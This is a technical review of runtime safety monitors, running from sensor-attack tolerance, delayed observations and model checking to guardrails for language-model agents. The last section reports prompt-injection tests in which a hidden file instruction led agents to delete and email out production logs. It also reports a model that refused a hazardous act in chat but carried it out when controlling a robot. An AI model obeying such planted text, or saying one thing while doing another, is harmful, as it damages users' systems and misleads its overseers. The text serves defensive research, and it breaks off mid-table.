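An attacker who takes over a sensor completely can make it report anything. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) works out how many sensors can be corrupt before a monitor can no longer tell whether it should intervene. In the mobile phone network it studies, a learned main controller manages the load on neighbouring cells, and the monitor switches to a verified fallback policy when the load approaches a dangerous level. Many of the monitor's measurements come from phones, which an attacker can easily own.

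Suppose the measurements have no noise and the attacker controls up to $q$ measurement channels. The monitor lets the main controller run until the state leaves a *trigger region*. Al-Eryani proves that this monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the system is *$2q$-sparse observable*, which means that the measurements still determine the state after any $2q$ channels are removed. The "only if" part also assumes that the main controller can drive the system into the states that cannot be determined from the remaining channels.

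Identical thermometers show why the number is $2q$ and not $q$. If one of three thermometers is corrupt, the other two agree and the monitor can trust them, but if one of two is corrupt, the monitor cannot tell which reading is false. In general, two explanations of the same readings may each require a different group of $q$ channels to be corrupt. The channels that are sound under both explanations must then be enough to determine the state, so a monitor with identical sensors needs at least $2q + 1$ of them.

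The monitor only needs to determine whether the state is near a safety limit. Al-Eryani therefore proves a weaker version of the condition, in which the remaining channels need to determine only the quantities in the safety requirement. In a model with eight channels and six cells arranged in a ring, the monitor tolerates one corrupt channel if every cell must avoid overload, two if only one particular cell must, and three if the requirement concerns the total load. However, narrowing the requirement to gain this tolerance removes protection against the other overloads.

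Bounds for random sensor error do not hold against an attacker because they depend on how often errors occur. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), for example, builds a shield that allows for uncertain perception, using error probabilities estimated from limited data. If three sensors each miss a danger 1 percent of the time, independently, all three miss it one time in a million, but an attacker who controls all three can make them miss it every time.

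When Al-Eryani's condition fails, a safe history and an unsafe one can produce identical measurements. The monitor then cannot tell them apart, even with more data, more computation or less noise.

### Trusted sensors and cautious switching

The most effective defence in Al-Eryani's model is to add measurements that the attacker cannot alter, such as counters inside the base station. If these measurements alone determine the state, the monitor can ignore every other channel. In the ring, where six channels depended on phones, the monitor tolerated only one corrupt channel with two trusted counters, but all six with three.

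The position of the counters also matters. Under the general test, which does not assume that any channel is trustworthy, the network tolerated two corrupt channels when the two counters were in adjacent cells, but only one when they were as far apart as possible. Another network could reverse this result, so Al-Eryani recommends computing the best positions instead of relying on intuition.

The monitor can also act on its whole information state, switching to the fallback as soon as any state compatible with the measurements lies outside the trigger region. Without noise, the true state is always among the compatible states, so the monitor cannot miss a real danger even if the system fails the observability condition. This makes the monitor less permissive, since it may interrupt a system that is safe.

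Al-Eryani simulated one attack against five monitors. The system was safe as long as its largest load deviation stayed below 1.

| How the monitor decides | Switched to fallback | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts one possible state, which the attacker selects | never | 52.9 |
| Uses a single best-fit estimate | step 14 | 0.770 |
| Switches whenever the possible states disagree | step 5 | 0.228 |
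| Uses the worst possible state | step 13 | 0.580 |
| Uses the worst possible state, but from out-of-date estimates | step 18 | 18.5 |

The monitor that used the worst possible state kept the system safe and left the main controller in charge for eight steps longer than the one that switched at any disagreement. The simple best-fit monitor also kept the system safe under this attack, but it has no guarantee against others. An attacker can still force any of these monitors to switch by driving the system to the edge of the trigger region. This disables the main controller but cannot cause an overload.

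With noise, the information state becomes wider. Suppose the total noise over the measurement period is at most $\bar{v}$, the main controller should be free to run up to a deviation of $\tau_0$, and the monitor switches at a larger deviation $\tau$. The monitor avoids unnecessary switches if and only if

$$\gamma \ \ge\ \frac{2\bar{v}}{\tau - \tau_0},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strongly a difference in the safety-relevant quantities shows up in the measurements after the removal of any $2q$ channels. The possible values of those quantities can differ by up to $2\bar{v}/\gamma$, and this spread has to fit between $\tau_0$ and $\tau$. In Al-Eryani's example, $\gamma$ is 0.913 and the gap is 0.1. Noise of 0.03 gives a spread of 0.066, which fits, but noise of 0.1 gives 0.219, which does not.

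A designer who ignores noise can also overestimate how many corrupt channels a system tolerates. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to simulated measurements, an error of about 0.14 percent in the model raised the apparent number of tolerable corrupt channels from one to three. The extra tolerance relied on differences too small to detect in practice.

Checking whether several sources agree does not replace a trusted measurement. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their messages matched what the others expected. When one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When an attack fed the agents false data, the system became unsafe but no score fell below 0.48, because every agent accurately reported the data it had received.

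An attacker could instead use the phones to create real traffic. The measurements would then be accurate, and the traffic would be an ordinary disturbance. In a simulation, the monitor switched correctly, and the fallback handled two extra sessions per period but not five.

The exact numbers depend on small, simplified networks. The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the same channels throughout, and an attacker who can change channels is harder to withstand.

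### Delayed observations

The last monitor in the table failed because it treated an old estimate as the current state. Delay creates uncertainty even when every sensor works, because the system may have changed state since the last observation. The information state then contains every state the system could have reached since that observation, given the monitor's commands over that time.

Suppose the walkway is five positions wide. Without delay, the monitor can win from all five. If its observations are one round old, it can predict the robot's position from its own steering, but the last gust may have moved the robot one position either way. The monitor can then win only if the predicted position is one of the middle three. If the observations are two rounds old, the monitor cannot win from any position, and would need a walkway seven positions wide to do so.

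Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*, prove that a longer delay never enlarges the winning region, because a monitor with fresh information could always wait before using it. They test this on a robot that must avoid a child in a room of four by four squares with two obstacles. The robot can escape by circling an obstacle and still wins when its information is one full round old, but it loses with any longer delay.

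A monitor with delayed observations must also store its recent commands, because its observations don't yet show their effects. A lookup table must cover every combination of an observed state and recent commands, so it can grow exponentially with the delay. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by adding one step of delay at a time and discarding losing states before adding the next. For a four-by-five-square room and a delay of three moves, this took 0.63 seconds, compared with 51 minutes for a direct method.

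These strategies also work when messages arrive out of order, if each message has a timestamp and arrives within the maximum delay. The monitor can hold an early message until the maximum delay has passed and then use it as if it had just arrived. With some extra planning, the strategies can handle a limited number of lost messages in a row.

In some games the monitor can win no matter how long the delay is. For example, a parked robot in a building where nothing moves needs no new information. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2023) proves that deciding whether a safety game has this property is PSPACE-complete, so probably no method is fast on all large games.

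In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues built shields of this kind for a driving simulator. They assumed that a pedestrian can move one metre every half second, so with a delay of 1.5 seconds the pedestrian could be three metres from the last observed position, and the shield has to brake earlier. There were no collisions in their tests. With longer delays, however, the shield often switched on and off several times during one approach to a junction, because it prepared for dangerous moves that the other car then did not make.

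They measured the effect of delay in a grid world where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The table gives averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected over a third fewer treasures, because the shield had to keep it further from the child's last known position. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also tried a shield whose corrections led to states that can tolerate longer delays. It intervened 11 percent less often at a delay of one step, but the advantage disappeared at three.

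## What a proof of safety covers

The driving shields of Cano Córdoba and colleagues assume that a pedestrian moves at most one metre every half second, so their guarantee does not cover a child who sprints into the road. Any proof that a monitor keeps a system safe depends on assumptions like this one. They fall under five premises:

1. The model contains every real behaviour, so the system never does anything the model excludes.
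2. Interventions work as modelled. If the brakes slow the robot in the model, they also slow the real robot.
3. The monitor acts in time, so each intervention takes effect before the opponent's next move.
4. The system starts in the winning region.
5. The code implements the strategy, which includes identifying the current state correctly.

The conclusion follows by induction. Let $W$ be the winning region, $\sigma(x)$ the intervention that the strategy prescribes in state $x$, and $T(x, \sigma(x))$ the set of states that can follow. A winning strategy satisfies

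$$T(x, \sigma(x)) \subseteq W \quad \text{for every } x \in W.$$

The first state, $x_0$, is in $W$ by the fourth premise. Now suppose that $x_k$ is in $W$. The monitor chooses $\sigma(x_k)$ by the fifth premise, and this intervention restricts the next move as it does in the model by the second and third. The real next state is one of those in $T(x_k, \sigma(x_k))$ by the first premise, so $x_{k+1}$ is also in $W$. The system therefore stays forever in $W$, which contains no catastrophic states.

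This reasoning is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. Even a small doubt about a premise can matter a great deal. Suppose a monitor has to intervene once every 1,000 hours, its brakes fail to respond once in 10,000 interventions, and each such failure leads to a catastrophe. Even if the proof about the strategy is rigorous, the catastrophe rate is then $10^{-7}$ per hour, a hundred times the limit in commercial aviation.

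### Doubts about the premises

Nobody can prove the first premise, that the model matches the world, because the evidence for it comes from a finite number of observations. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a significant deviation from the model invalidates the guarantee. They add that a more detailed model may predict less accurately than the simple one it replaces.

Designers usually add a disturbance to the model to cover the difference between it and reality. Hsu and colleagues point out that a model of this kind can be found to fit any recorded history, but the next hour of operation may still fall outside the model's disturbance bound. A program can also check the assumptions behind a proof while the system runs, which Masson describes as a way to combine runtime verification with model checking. This check detects an error only after the system has done something the model excludes, when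 there may not be time to react.

The second premise is doubtful because an intervention may fail in the situation that calls for it. If a robot speeds up because its brakes are faulty, applying the same brakes will not help. SMOF assumes that the monitor's safety channel is free of faults, which engineers must achieve through redundancy and verification. Hobbs and colleagues describe simple software checks, such as noticing when a component stops sending its "heartbeat" signal or when a reading falls outside a reasonable range. These checks can reveal a fault, but the monitor still needs another intervention that works.

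Timing is easy to overlook because a discrete model may not represent it. A step in SMOF's models has no fixed length, so the next state could be a millisecond or a minute away. A model checker therefore cannot detect that the real brakes engage too late. The designer has to rule this out separately by making the margin large enough for the worst-case delay. Limited computing power can lengthen the delay, and Hobbs and colleagues note that weight, power, vibration and radiation restrict the computers a vehicle can carry.

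The fourth premise matters because, although many robots start at rest, a monitor may also become active while the system is already moving. Several of the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list for Auto GCAS forbid an automatic recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when its nose points too far above its direction of travel. The pilot can also turn the system off. A proof about the recovery manoeuvre covers none of these periods, and the aircraft must be in the winning region when protection resumes.

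The monitor can check whether its fallback policy would succeed from the current state. If it would not, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a controller that steers the system back towards the safe set. They caution that another manoeuvre might do less damage when a collision is already inevitable.

The objection to the fifth premise is that the monitor is itself software and may contain bugs. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?", since a second monitor would need a third to check it. They answer by keeping the monitor simple and verifying its components separately. For each component, engineers state what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. If each guarantee meets the next component's assumptions, the separate proofs combine into a proof about the whole monitor.

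The engineers must also have verified the right property. SMOF derives rules formally from a safety invariant, but the hazard analysis that produces the invariant is not formal. If the analysis misses a hazard, correct code will enforce an incomplete set of rules.

### How a model checker tests a finished strategy

A designer can test a strategy without solving the game again. Once the strategy is fixed, only the opponent still has choices to make, so the question is whether any sequence of its moves reaches a catastrophic state. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* expresses the requirement as

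$$AG\,\neg\text{cata}.$$

This means that no state the system can reach is catastrophic. For the mobile robot, $\text{cata}$ stands for speed 2 with the arm extended.

We can check the formula by searching forwards from the initial state, whereas the attractor algorithm works backwards from catastrophe. Suppose the mobile robot starts at speed 0 with its arm folded, and the rules make it brake at speed 1 with the arm extended and lock a folded arm at speeds 1 and 2. After one step it can be at speed 0 or 1 with the arm in either position. After two steps it can also be at speed 2 with the arm folded. A third step adds no new states. The search has then covered all 15 transitions that the rules allow, and none of them leads to the catastrophic state. This proves that the robot cannot reach that state in the model, which a stress test with a trained opponent could not prove.

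When the formula is false, the model checker returns a path that leads to catastrophe. SMOF's interactive method uses these paths to build a strategy one rule at a time. By default, it picks the last state before the catastrophe and tests each intervention $i$ there with the formula

$$i \rightarrow (\text{precondition}_i \wedge AX\,\neg\text{cata}),$$

where $AX$ means "in every possible next state". The software suggests an intervention if the monitor can use it in that state and it rules out catastrophe on the next step.

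For the mobile robot, the first path to catastrophe ended with the arm extended at speed 1, and braking was the only suggested intervention. The second passed through speed 1 with the arm folded, where either braking or locking the arm would work. Machin and colleagues chose the lock because it did not reduce permissiveness. They made the same choice for the third path, which passed through speed 2 with the arm folded. The model checker then found no more paths to catastrophe.

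### Why extra transitions affect permissiveness but not safety

A safety result still holds if the designer forgets a constraint and the model therefore contains transitions that the real system cannot make. The formula $AG\,\neg\text{cata}$ means that no path in the model reaches a catastrophic state, and those paths include all of the real system's paths.

A permissiveness result may not hold for the real system, because it requires only that some path leads to a useful state, and that path may exist only in the model.

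Suppose the monitor brakes whenever the mobile robot reaches speed 1, whatever its arm is doing, and locks the arm at speed 2. A robot that starts at rest can then never reach speed 2. Now suppose the designer mistakenly lets the model jump from speed 0 to speed 2 while the arm is folded. The model checker will correctly report that the strategy is safe, since the arm is locked after the jump. It will also report that the robot can reach speed 2, which is false for the real robot.

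SMOF's permissiveness tests ignore paths on which two independent quantities, such as the speed and the arm position, change in the same step. Such changes are possible, but Machin and colleagues argue that a robot's ability to do its work should not depend on these coincidences.

The strictest of SMOF's permissiveness tests also requires that the robot can stay in a state after reaching it:

$$AG\,EF(s \wedge EG\,s).$$

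Here $EG\,s$ means that some path remains in $s$ forever. This "continuous reachability" test detects a strategy that lets the robot reach its top speed but brakes immediately afterwards. The strategy Machin and colleagues chose fails the test in only one state, speed 1 with the arm extended, where the monitor has to brake.

### The Universal Safety Filter Theorem

Model checking tests one strategy at a time. Hsu and colleagues give a general condition for safety filters in their Universal Safety Filter Theorem. They treat a filter as a fallback policy $\pi$, a check $\Delta$ that scores each command, and an intervention scheme $\phi$ that decides which command to send to the actuators.

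Let $\eta$ be the monitor's information, which is either the exact state or a set of possible states. Let $\Omega_\pi$ contain every $\eta$ from which the fallback policy would keep the system safe forever, and let $F$ contain every $\eta$ that leaves open the possibility that the system is already in a catastrophic state. The check must satisfy

$$\Delta(\eta, u) \ge 0 \ \Longrightarrow\ \eta \notin F \ \text{ and } \ f(\eta, u, d) \in \Omega_\pi \ \text{ for every } d \in D,$$

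where $f$ gives the monitor's information after the next step. A command may pass only if the fallback policy would still work afterwards, whatever the disturbance does. The arrow points one way, so a check may reject safe commands. This makes the monitor less permissive but does not make it unsafe.

The intervention scheme must satisfy

$$\Delta(\eta, \pi(\eta)) \ge 0 \ \Longrightarrow\ \Delta(\eta, \phi(\eta, u)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } u.$$

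The filter must send a command that passes the check whenever the fallback policy's command would pass. The theorem is that if the fallback policy passes the check at the start, the system stays safe for all time under any main controller. The filter may never have to use the fallback policy, but it must always keep it available.

The two definitions leave one case uncovered. An overcautious check could pass the fallback policy at one step and reject every command at the next, including the fallback. The second condition would then place no limit on the filter, which could let a fatal command through. The filter can avoid this by applying the fallback policy whenever the main controller's command fails the check, as the switching filters that Hsu and colleagues give as examples already do. The system is still in $\Omega_\pi$ when the command fails, so the fallback policy keeps it safe and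 the induction continues.

The theorem yields guarantees for several kinds of monitor, including filters based on the value function, control barrier functions, model predictive shielding, and the rule that a robot must be able to stop within known free space. They differ in how they compute the check and how strongly they intervene, but each needs a fallback that works from every state the monitor might allow.

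### From avoiding catastrophe to completing a task

The theorem covers requirements of the form "never enter these states". *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) extends safety filters to requirements such as "eventually reach the goal" and "stay in this area until the goal is reached". A filter for such a requirement must do more than check that success is still possible after each command.

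A controller can make a best-scoring choice at every step and still never complete its task. For example, a system might have two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that picks the next state at each step and has to reach state 1 eventually. If it picks 0, it can still pick 1 on the next step, so the task is still achievable and both choices get the same score. The controller can therefore keep picking 0 forever. Safety doesn't have this problem, because it only requires the system to avoid catastrophe at every step.

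The solution gives the task a deadline. It computes the shortest time in which the system, given its history so far, can still achieve the best possible result, and adds a timer to the state so that the controller can no longer postpone the task indefinitely. The value function depends on the history because the system may already have completed some parts of the task or broken some of its conditions.

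In a test with a small Crazyflie drone, an ordinary safety filter kept the drone safe but did not make it complete its specification, while the new filter did both. The method covers a broad class of specifications, but not all. Its model is deterministic and includes no disturbance, so the guarantee does not yet cover an opponent that tries to stop the system from finishing.

### When two safe sets of rules conflict

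A proof for one safety invariant may fail once the monitor also has to enforce another. Masson gives the example of an autonomous car that must brake when it is too close to the car ahead and speed up when the car behind is too close. If both cars are too close, it cannot obey both rules.

A game shows that this can happen even when each rule is a perfect strategy for its own hazard. In every round, the monitor can move its car one length forwards or backwards relative to the traffic, or hold its place. Each of the other cars can then come one length closer. The monitor can preserve the gap by falling back one length each round if the only danger is the car ahead, or by moving forwards one length if the only danger is the car behind. It wins either game from any positive gap.

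If the opponent controls both cars, it can shrink the two gaps by a combined two lengths per round. The car in the middle can't prevent this, because any move that widens one gap narrows the other by the same amount. Starting with three lengths on each side, the opponent can force a collision within three rounds. The winning region of the combined game is empty. In general, the winning region of a combined game is never larger than the overlap of the separate regions, and it may be much smaller.

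To check for such conflicts, designers who use SMOF merge the models and strategies for the separate invariants into a single model. If two models divide the same quantity differently, the merged model uses the thresholds from both. For an airport maintenance robot made by Sterela, one model divided speed into three levels and another into two, stopped and moving. The merged model had four levels: stopped, moving safely, close to the limit and over it.

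The model checker can detect a direct contradiction between rules, such as braking and accelerating at once, because the merged model then has no possible next state. Without this check, contradictory rules could appear perfectly safe, because removing transitions cannot create a path to catastrophe in the model. A real car would keep moving even where the model has no next state.

Other conflicts do not show up in the model because it leaves out the relevant physical detail. Designers therefore list the pairs of interventions that the monitor must not use together. For each forbidden pair $i$ and $j$, the model checker tests

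$$AG\,\neg(i \wedge j).$$

It also repeats the permissiveness tests, since an intervention for one invariant may block states that the robot needs under another.

The four strategies for the Sterela robot passed these checks. In the merged model for the factory robot, the rules about its arm and the rules about boxes on its base could trigger interventions at the same time. Machin and colleagues removed some of the overlap by assuming that the arm's speed limit $V_0$ was below the level at which the box rules begin to apply. The arm lock could still coincide with braking or the gripper lock, but these interventions are compatible.

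The same problem arises with aircraft monitors. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that must avoid other aircraft, the ground and no-fly zones, and could be about to violate several of these limits at once. They say that how best to design a monitor with several recovery manoeuvres is an open research question.

### Between one check and the next

A monitor checks the state at intervals, but a physical system keeps moving between checks. A proof about the states at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on does not automatically cover the motion in between.

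Suppose a monitor simulates the path of a car moving at 20 m/s and tests one point every 0.1 seconds. The points are 2 m apart, so the monitor could approve a path that runs through a lamp post between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that testing sampled points does not strictly prove that a path is safe, but they consider it sufficient for most practical purposes.

The designer can test points closer together or add a margin. With a top speed $v$ and a sampling interval $\Delta t$, the car is never further than $v\,\Delta t/2$ from the nearest sampled point. If every sampled point is more than this distance from every obstacle, the whole path is clear. In the example, this margin is 1 m.

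A control barrier function also needs an adjustment. In continuous time, it may allow $h$ to fall at any rate up to $\alpha h$. If the monitor updates its command only every $\Delta t$ seconds and $h$ falls at a constant rate in between, then by the next update

$$h_{\text{next}} \ \ge\ h - \alpha h\,\Delta t = (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)\,h.$$

This stays positive only if $\alpha$ is below $1/\Delta t$, so with ten updates per second $\alpha$ must be below 10. Hsu and colleagues include this limit in their proof but neglect the error from treating the rate as constant. They note that practical filters usually enforce a slightly stricter condition to compensate.

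### Comparing ACAS X with its proof

Some monitors are too complicated to verify directly, but engineers can still compare their decisions with a proof. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent mid-air collisions, advises pilots to climb or descend at particular rates when another aircraft comes too close. Any guarantee therefore also depends on the pilot responding correctly and in time.

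The advice comes from a lookup table. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the table divides a five-dimensional state space into 29,212,664 regions, and a direct proof would have to cover at least half a trillion cases.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out the positions in which each piece of advice is safe and proved this for a model of the aircraft's motion. They then compared the proved regions with the advice in the table.

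The model surrounds each aircraft with a protected zone shaped like a hockey puck. Seen from the side, the path of an aircraft following the advice curves up or down while its vertical speed changes, then continues in a straight line. Advice is safe in a given position if no such path takes either aircraft into the other's protected zone. The first version of the model requires the advice to remain safe without later correction.

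*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the central theorem in this form, where $L$ means that the current advice is safe:

$$(\textit{init} \wedge L) \rightarrow \big[\big((\textit{advisory};\,?L \ \cup\ \textit{skip});\ \textit{acc};\ \textit{motion}\big)^{*}\big]\ \textit{nocol}.$$

The star means that the steps inside the brackets can repeat any number of times. In each repetition, the system either issues new advice that passes the test $L$ or keeps the old advice. The aircraft then chooses its acceleration and moves. The square brackets mean that the result, no collision, holds after every possible run. The proof is another induction, with $L$ in place of the winning region.

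The theorem covers only advice that passes the test, and the ACAS X table may contain advice that does not, so the theorem does not prove that ACAS X is safe. In the comparison, the table's advice fell within the proved region in some positions and was therefore safe there under the model's assumptions. In other positions, it conflicted with the theorem.

A conflict does not necessarily mean the aircraft would collide, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice as an encounter develops, and the first version of the model leaves out these corrections. Jeannin and colleagues therefore extended the proof to cover subsequent advice. The remaining conflicts give developers specific encounters to examine, which they might not find by simulating typical flights.

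*Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017) comes from a group that became the independent verification and validation team for ACAS X in 2013. In *Formal verification of ACAS X, an industrial airborne collision avoidance system*, Jeannin and colleagues report an expanded comparison with a more recent version. They also observe that companies rarely design industrial systems with verification in mind.

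The proof took on the order of hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). The method in that paper automatically generates a formula for the safe region from the shape of the aircraft's path. Because such formulas use symbols for quantities like acceleration, engineers can adapt them to new versions of ACAS X without starting again.

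Later work also made the opponent more realistic. The 2021 paper models an encounter as a game in which the pilots of the two aircraft decide independently, and verifies safe regions for that game with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

### When not to add a monitor

A monitor needs its own model, tests and safety argument, so adding one can increase the evidence required for certification. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller is enough, where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively, or where ordinary simulation and testing can give enough confidence in it. They also warn that a monitor may add unnecessary complexity to a system that is not critical to safety or to its mission.

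Runtime assurance best suits a critical system whose task requires a complex controller, such as a neural network, that engineers cannot certify by conventional means. Even then, Hobbs and colleagues expect designers to have some confidence in the main controller's safety before adding the monitor.

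## Applying the game to language models

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an *agent* by connecting it to software tools, so that some of its output becomes *tool calls* that send an email, issue a refund or delete a file, for example. The model is then a main controller that nobody can fully verify, and a *guardrail* is the monitor that checks its output. Most guardrails classify each output as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones, but several research groups have tried to build guardrails that play a safety game instead.

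### The human–AI safety game

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) defines the game for an AI system that interacts with a person. In one of its examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the child may pick a metal one and put it in the microwave. The chatbot can prevent this by asking the child to take a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

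The state of the game has three parts:

$$z = [\,s,\ z^{\text{AI}},\ z^{\text{H}}\,]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, including what the bowl is made of, and $z^{\text{H}}$ is the person's beliefs and intentions. The AI has direct access only to $z^{\text{AI}}$, its internal representation of the interaction so far. This is its information state, because the same conversation could fit many states of the world and of the person's mind.

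One player is the AI, which chooses its outputs. The other is an imaginary adversary that chooses what the person does. The person's actions are the disturbance, as wind is for an aircraft, even though the person isn't hostile. The designer limits the adversary to a set of "allowable" human actions, which serves as the disturbance bound. The set could contain everything a person might do, or leave out reckless behaviour, such as knowingly doing something harmful.

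A catastrophe is a violation of one of the person's critical needs. Bajcsy and Fisac give the examples of someone being physically injured, financially ruined, socially ostracised or psychologically harmed. They distinguish critical needs from preferences, which an AI can trade off against one another. Since the AI cannot observe every harm, the game treats $z^{\text{AI}}$ as catastrophic whenever the AI judges that a harm may have occurred.

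The value function then has the same form as for a vehicle, and the theorem about safety filters still applies, with allowable human behaviour in place of the disturbance. However, the guarantee covers only harm that the AI can detect, so a chatbot can satisfy the theorem even when it fails to detect that a remark has hurt someone.

The value equation also averages over what the AI may observe next, whereas a strict worst-case analysis would take the minimum. Suppose nine observations in ten lead to a value of 3 and the tenth leads to −1. The average is 2.6, so the state counts as safe even though one observation in ten leads to a lost state.

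### A guardrail that learns to recover

Bajcsy and Fisac's paper is a roadmap and does not train a filter. They later built one with Pandya, Bland and colleagues in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025). The group objects to guardrails that only refuse, because an AI that stops steering a car headed for an obstacle causes a crash.

Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model with about a billion parameters. It learns by trial and error in a simulator, which measures the safety margin $\ell$ after each action. For an output $a$ in situation $z$, it learns a score

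$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s_+) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s_+),\ \max_{a_+} Q(z_+,a_+)\Big\},$$

where $s_+$ and $z_+$ are the world and the guardrail's representation of it after the action. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the score is roughly the smallest margin the system will have if it takes this action and then does its best to stay safe. The term with $1-\gamma$ makes the learning process converge. The guardrail lets the main model's output through if its score is positive, and otherwise substitutes an output of its own with a high score.

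This equation has no minimum over disturbances, so ReGuard does not model an opponent. Pandya and colleagues mention the version with an opponent only in a footnote.

In the first of three simulated tests, a car moves at a constant 10 m/s past two obstacles. Every half second, the model reads a written description of the scene and chooses left, right or straight ahead. The table shows the results when each model steers throughout.

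| Who steers | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models had no training for this task, and newer ones may do much better. The fairer comparison is with the third row, whose model was trained on verdicts about single actions instead of their eventual consequences.

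ReGuard was less reliable at detecting actions from which its fallback policy could not recover, identifying only 56 percent of them as unsafe. Missing these actions is the more dangerous kind of error because the monitor then waits too long to intervene.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to protect three other language models. They compared it with a classifier, modelled on the guardrail LlamaGuard, that predicted whether the next action would cause a crash. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it refused. The cars reached the goal no more often than without it. A fallback could reach the goal in 81.9 percent of runs by itself, but adding it to the classifier barely helped, because the classifier detected danger too late for any fallback to work. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with all three models.

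The second test used a shopping agent with up to ten items in its cart, a budget of $50 and time to remove five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each stayed within budget for seven of eight carts, while the smaller models without this training did so for four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank the better systems.

In the third test, the guardrail could only advise a driver, played by another language model. It raised the share of successful drives from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. With a second driver, which did the opposite of any advice that did not sound urgent, 57.1 percent of drives still failed. The researchers supplied the correct steering direction, so this test measured how well ReGuard could persuade the driver, not whether it could choose the direction itself.

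Pandya and colleagues say that ReGuard, like most systems based on deep learning, has no formal guarantees, though statistical methods could add some after training. It also needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, which many tasks lack.

Other researchers apply the same mathematics inside the model. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, estimate which partly written answers lead to harmful ones. In practice they follow only the continuation in which the model always picks its most probable token, so neither player has any choices. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses control barrier functions to shift the model's internal state as little as possible towards a learned safe region. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) proves a guarantee for a related method, but the guarantee excludes prompts that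 start outside the safe region.

### A worst case computed from logs

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, bring the opponent back. They reduce an agent's whole transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write files and whether the user has confirmed a change. The monitor permits a set of tool calls $\mathcal{D}(s)$ in each state $s$, always including HALT, which hands control to a person. The worst-case probability of catastrophe within $k$ steps is then

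$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{D}(s)}\ \max_{q \in \mathcal{C}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

The opponent picks the tool call $a$ from those the monitor permits, and the probabilities $q$ of its possible results from a set $\mathcal{C}$ consistent with the agent's past logs. An algorithm forbids calls one at a time until the probability falls below a chosen limit. The limit then holds, at a set confidence level based on the logs, for any language model used with the monitor, so a developer can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

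Baheri and Wei tested this on a simulated file system, using 4,000 logged episodes in which a careful agent never did anything dangerous. A simpler monitor that treated the logged frequencies as exact assigned zero probability to the unseen dangers and certified the system as safe, yet an adversarial controller caused harm every time. The robust monitor assumed the worst case for calls missing from the logs and prevented all harm, while forbidding only 4.2 percent of the combinations of state and call.

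Seven controllers, six of them based on small language models, then ran for 150 episodes each. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the monitor, the worst controller caused harm in 84.7 percent of episodes. With the monitor, no controller caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes. Zero harmful episodes out of 150 puts each controller's true rate of harm below about 2 percent with 95 percent confidence.

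One model completed its task in 38.7 percent of episodes with the monitor and 3.3 percent without it. The model tended to change file permissions before getting confirmation, and when the monitor blocked the call and prompted it again, it sought confirmation.

### Enforcing written rules on tool calls

A guardrail can also check each tool call against written rules, without predicting anything. It is better to check the call than the conversation, because what a model says can differ from what it does. In one task in *SayDo* (2026), a model refused a hazardous request to light a candle in every chat episode, but lit it in every episode in which it controlled a simulated robot.

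In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write such rules in Lean, a programming language with computer-checked proofs. LeanGuard allows a call only if a rule permits it, it meets every requirement that applies, and no rule prohibits it. Rules can refer to earlier events, such as the customer's confirmation of this exact exchange. If information is missing, LeanGuard denies the call. Sankar and colleagues prove that its decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules.

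A monitor needs no lookahead if every catastrophe requires a tool call and the monitor can always block that call. It can wait until the agent proposes the harmful call itself. A monitor for a moving car does need lookahead, because the car can crash without any further command.

Sankar and colleagues tested five models on two benchmarks. In $\tau^2$-bench, agents handle requests from simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. In DTap, attackers try to redirect the agent, either directly or through text that its tools return. After each denial, LeanGuard reported the broken rule to the agent.

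| | No guardrail | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
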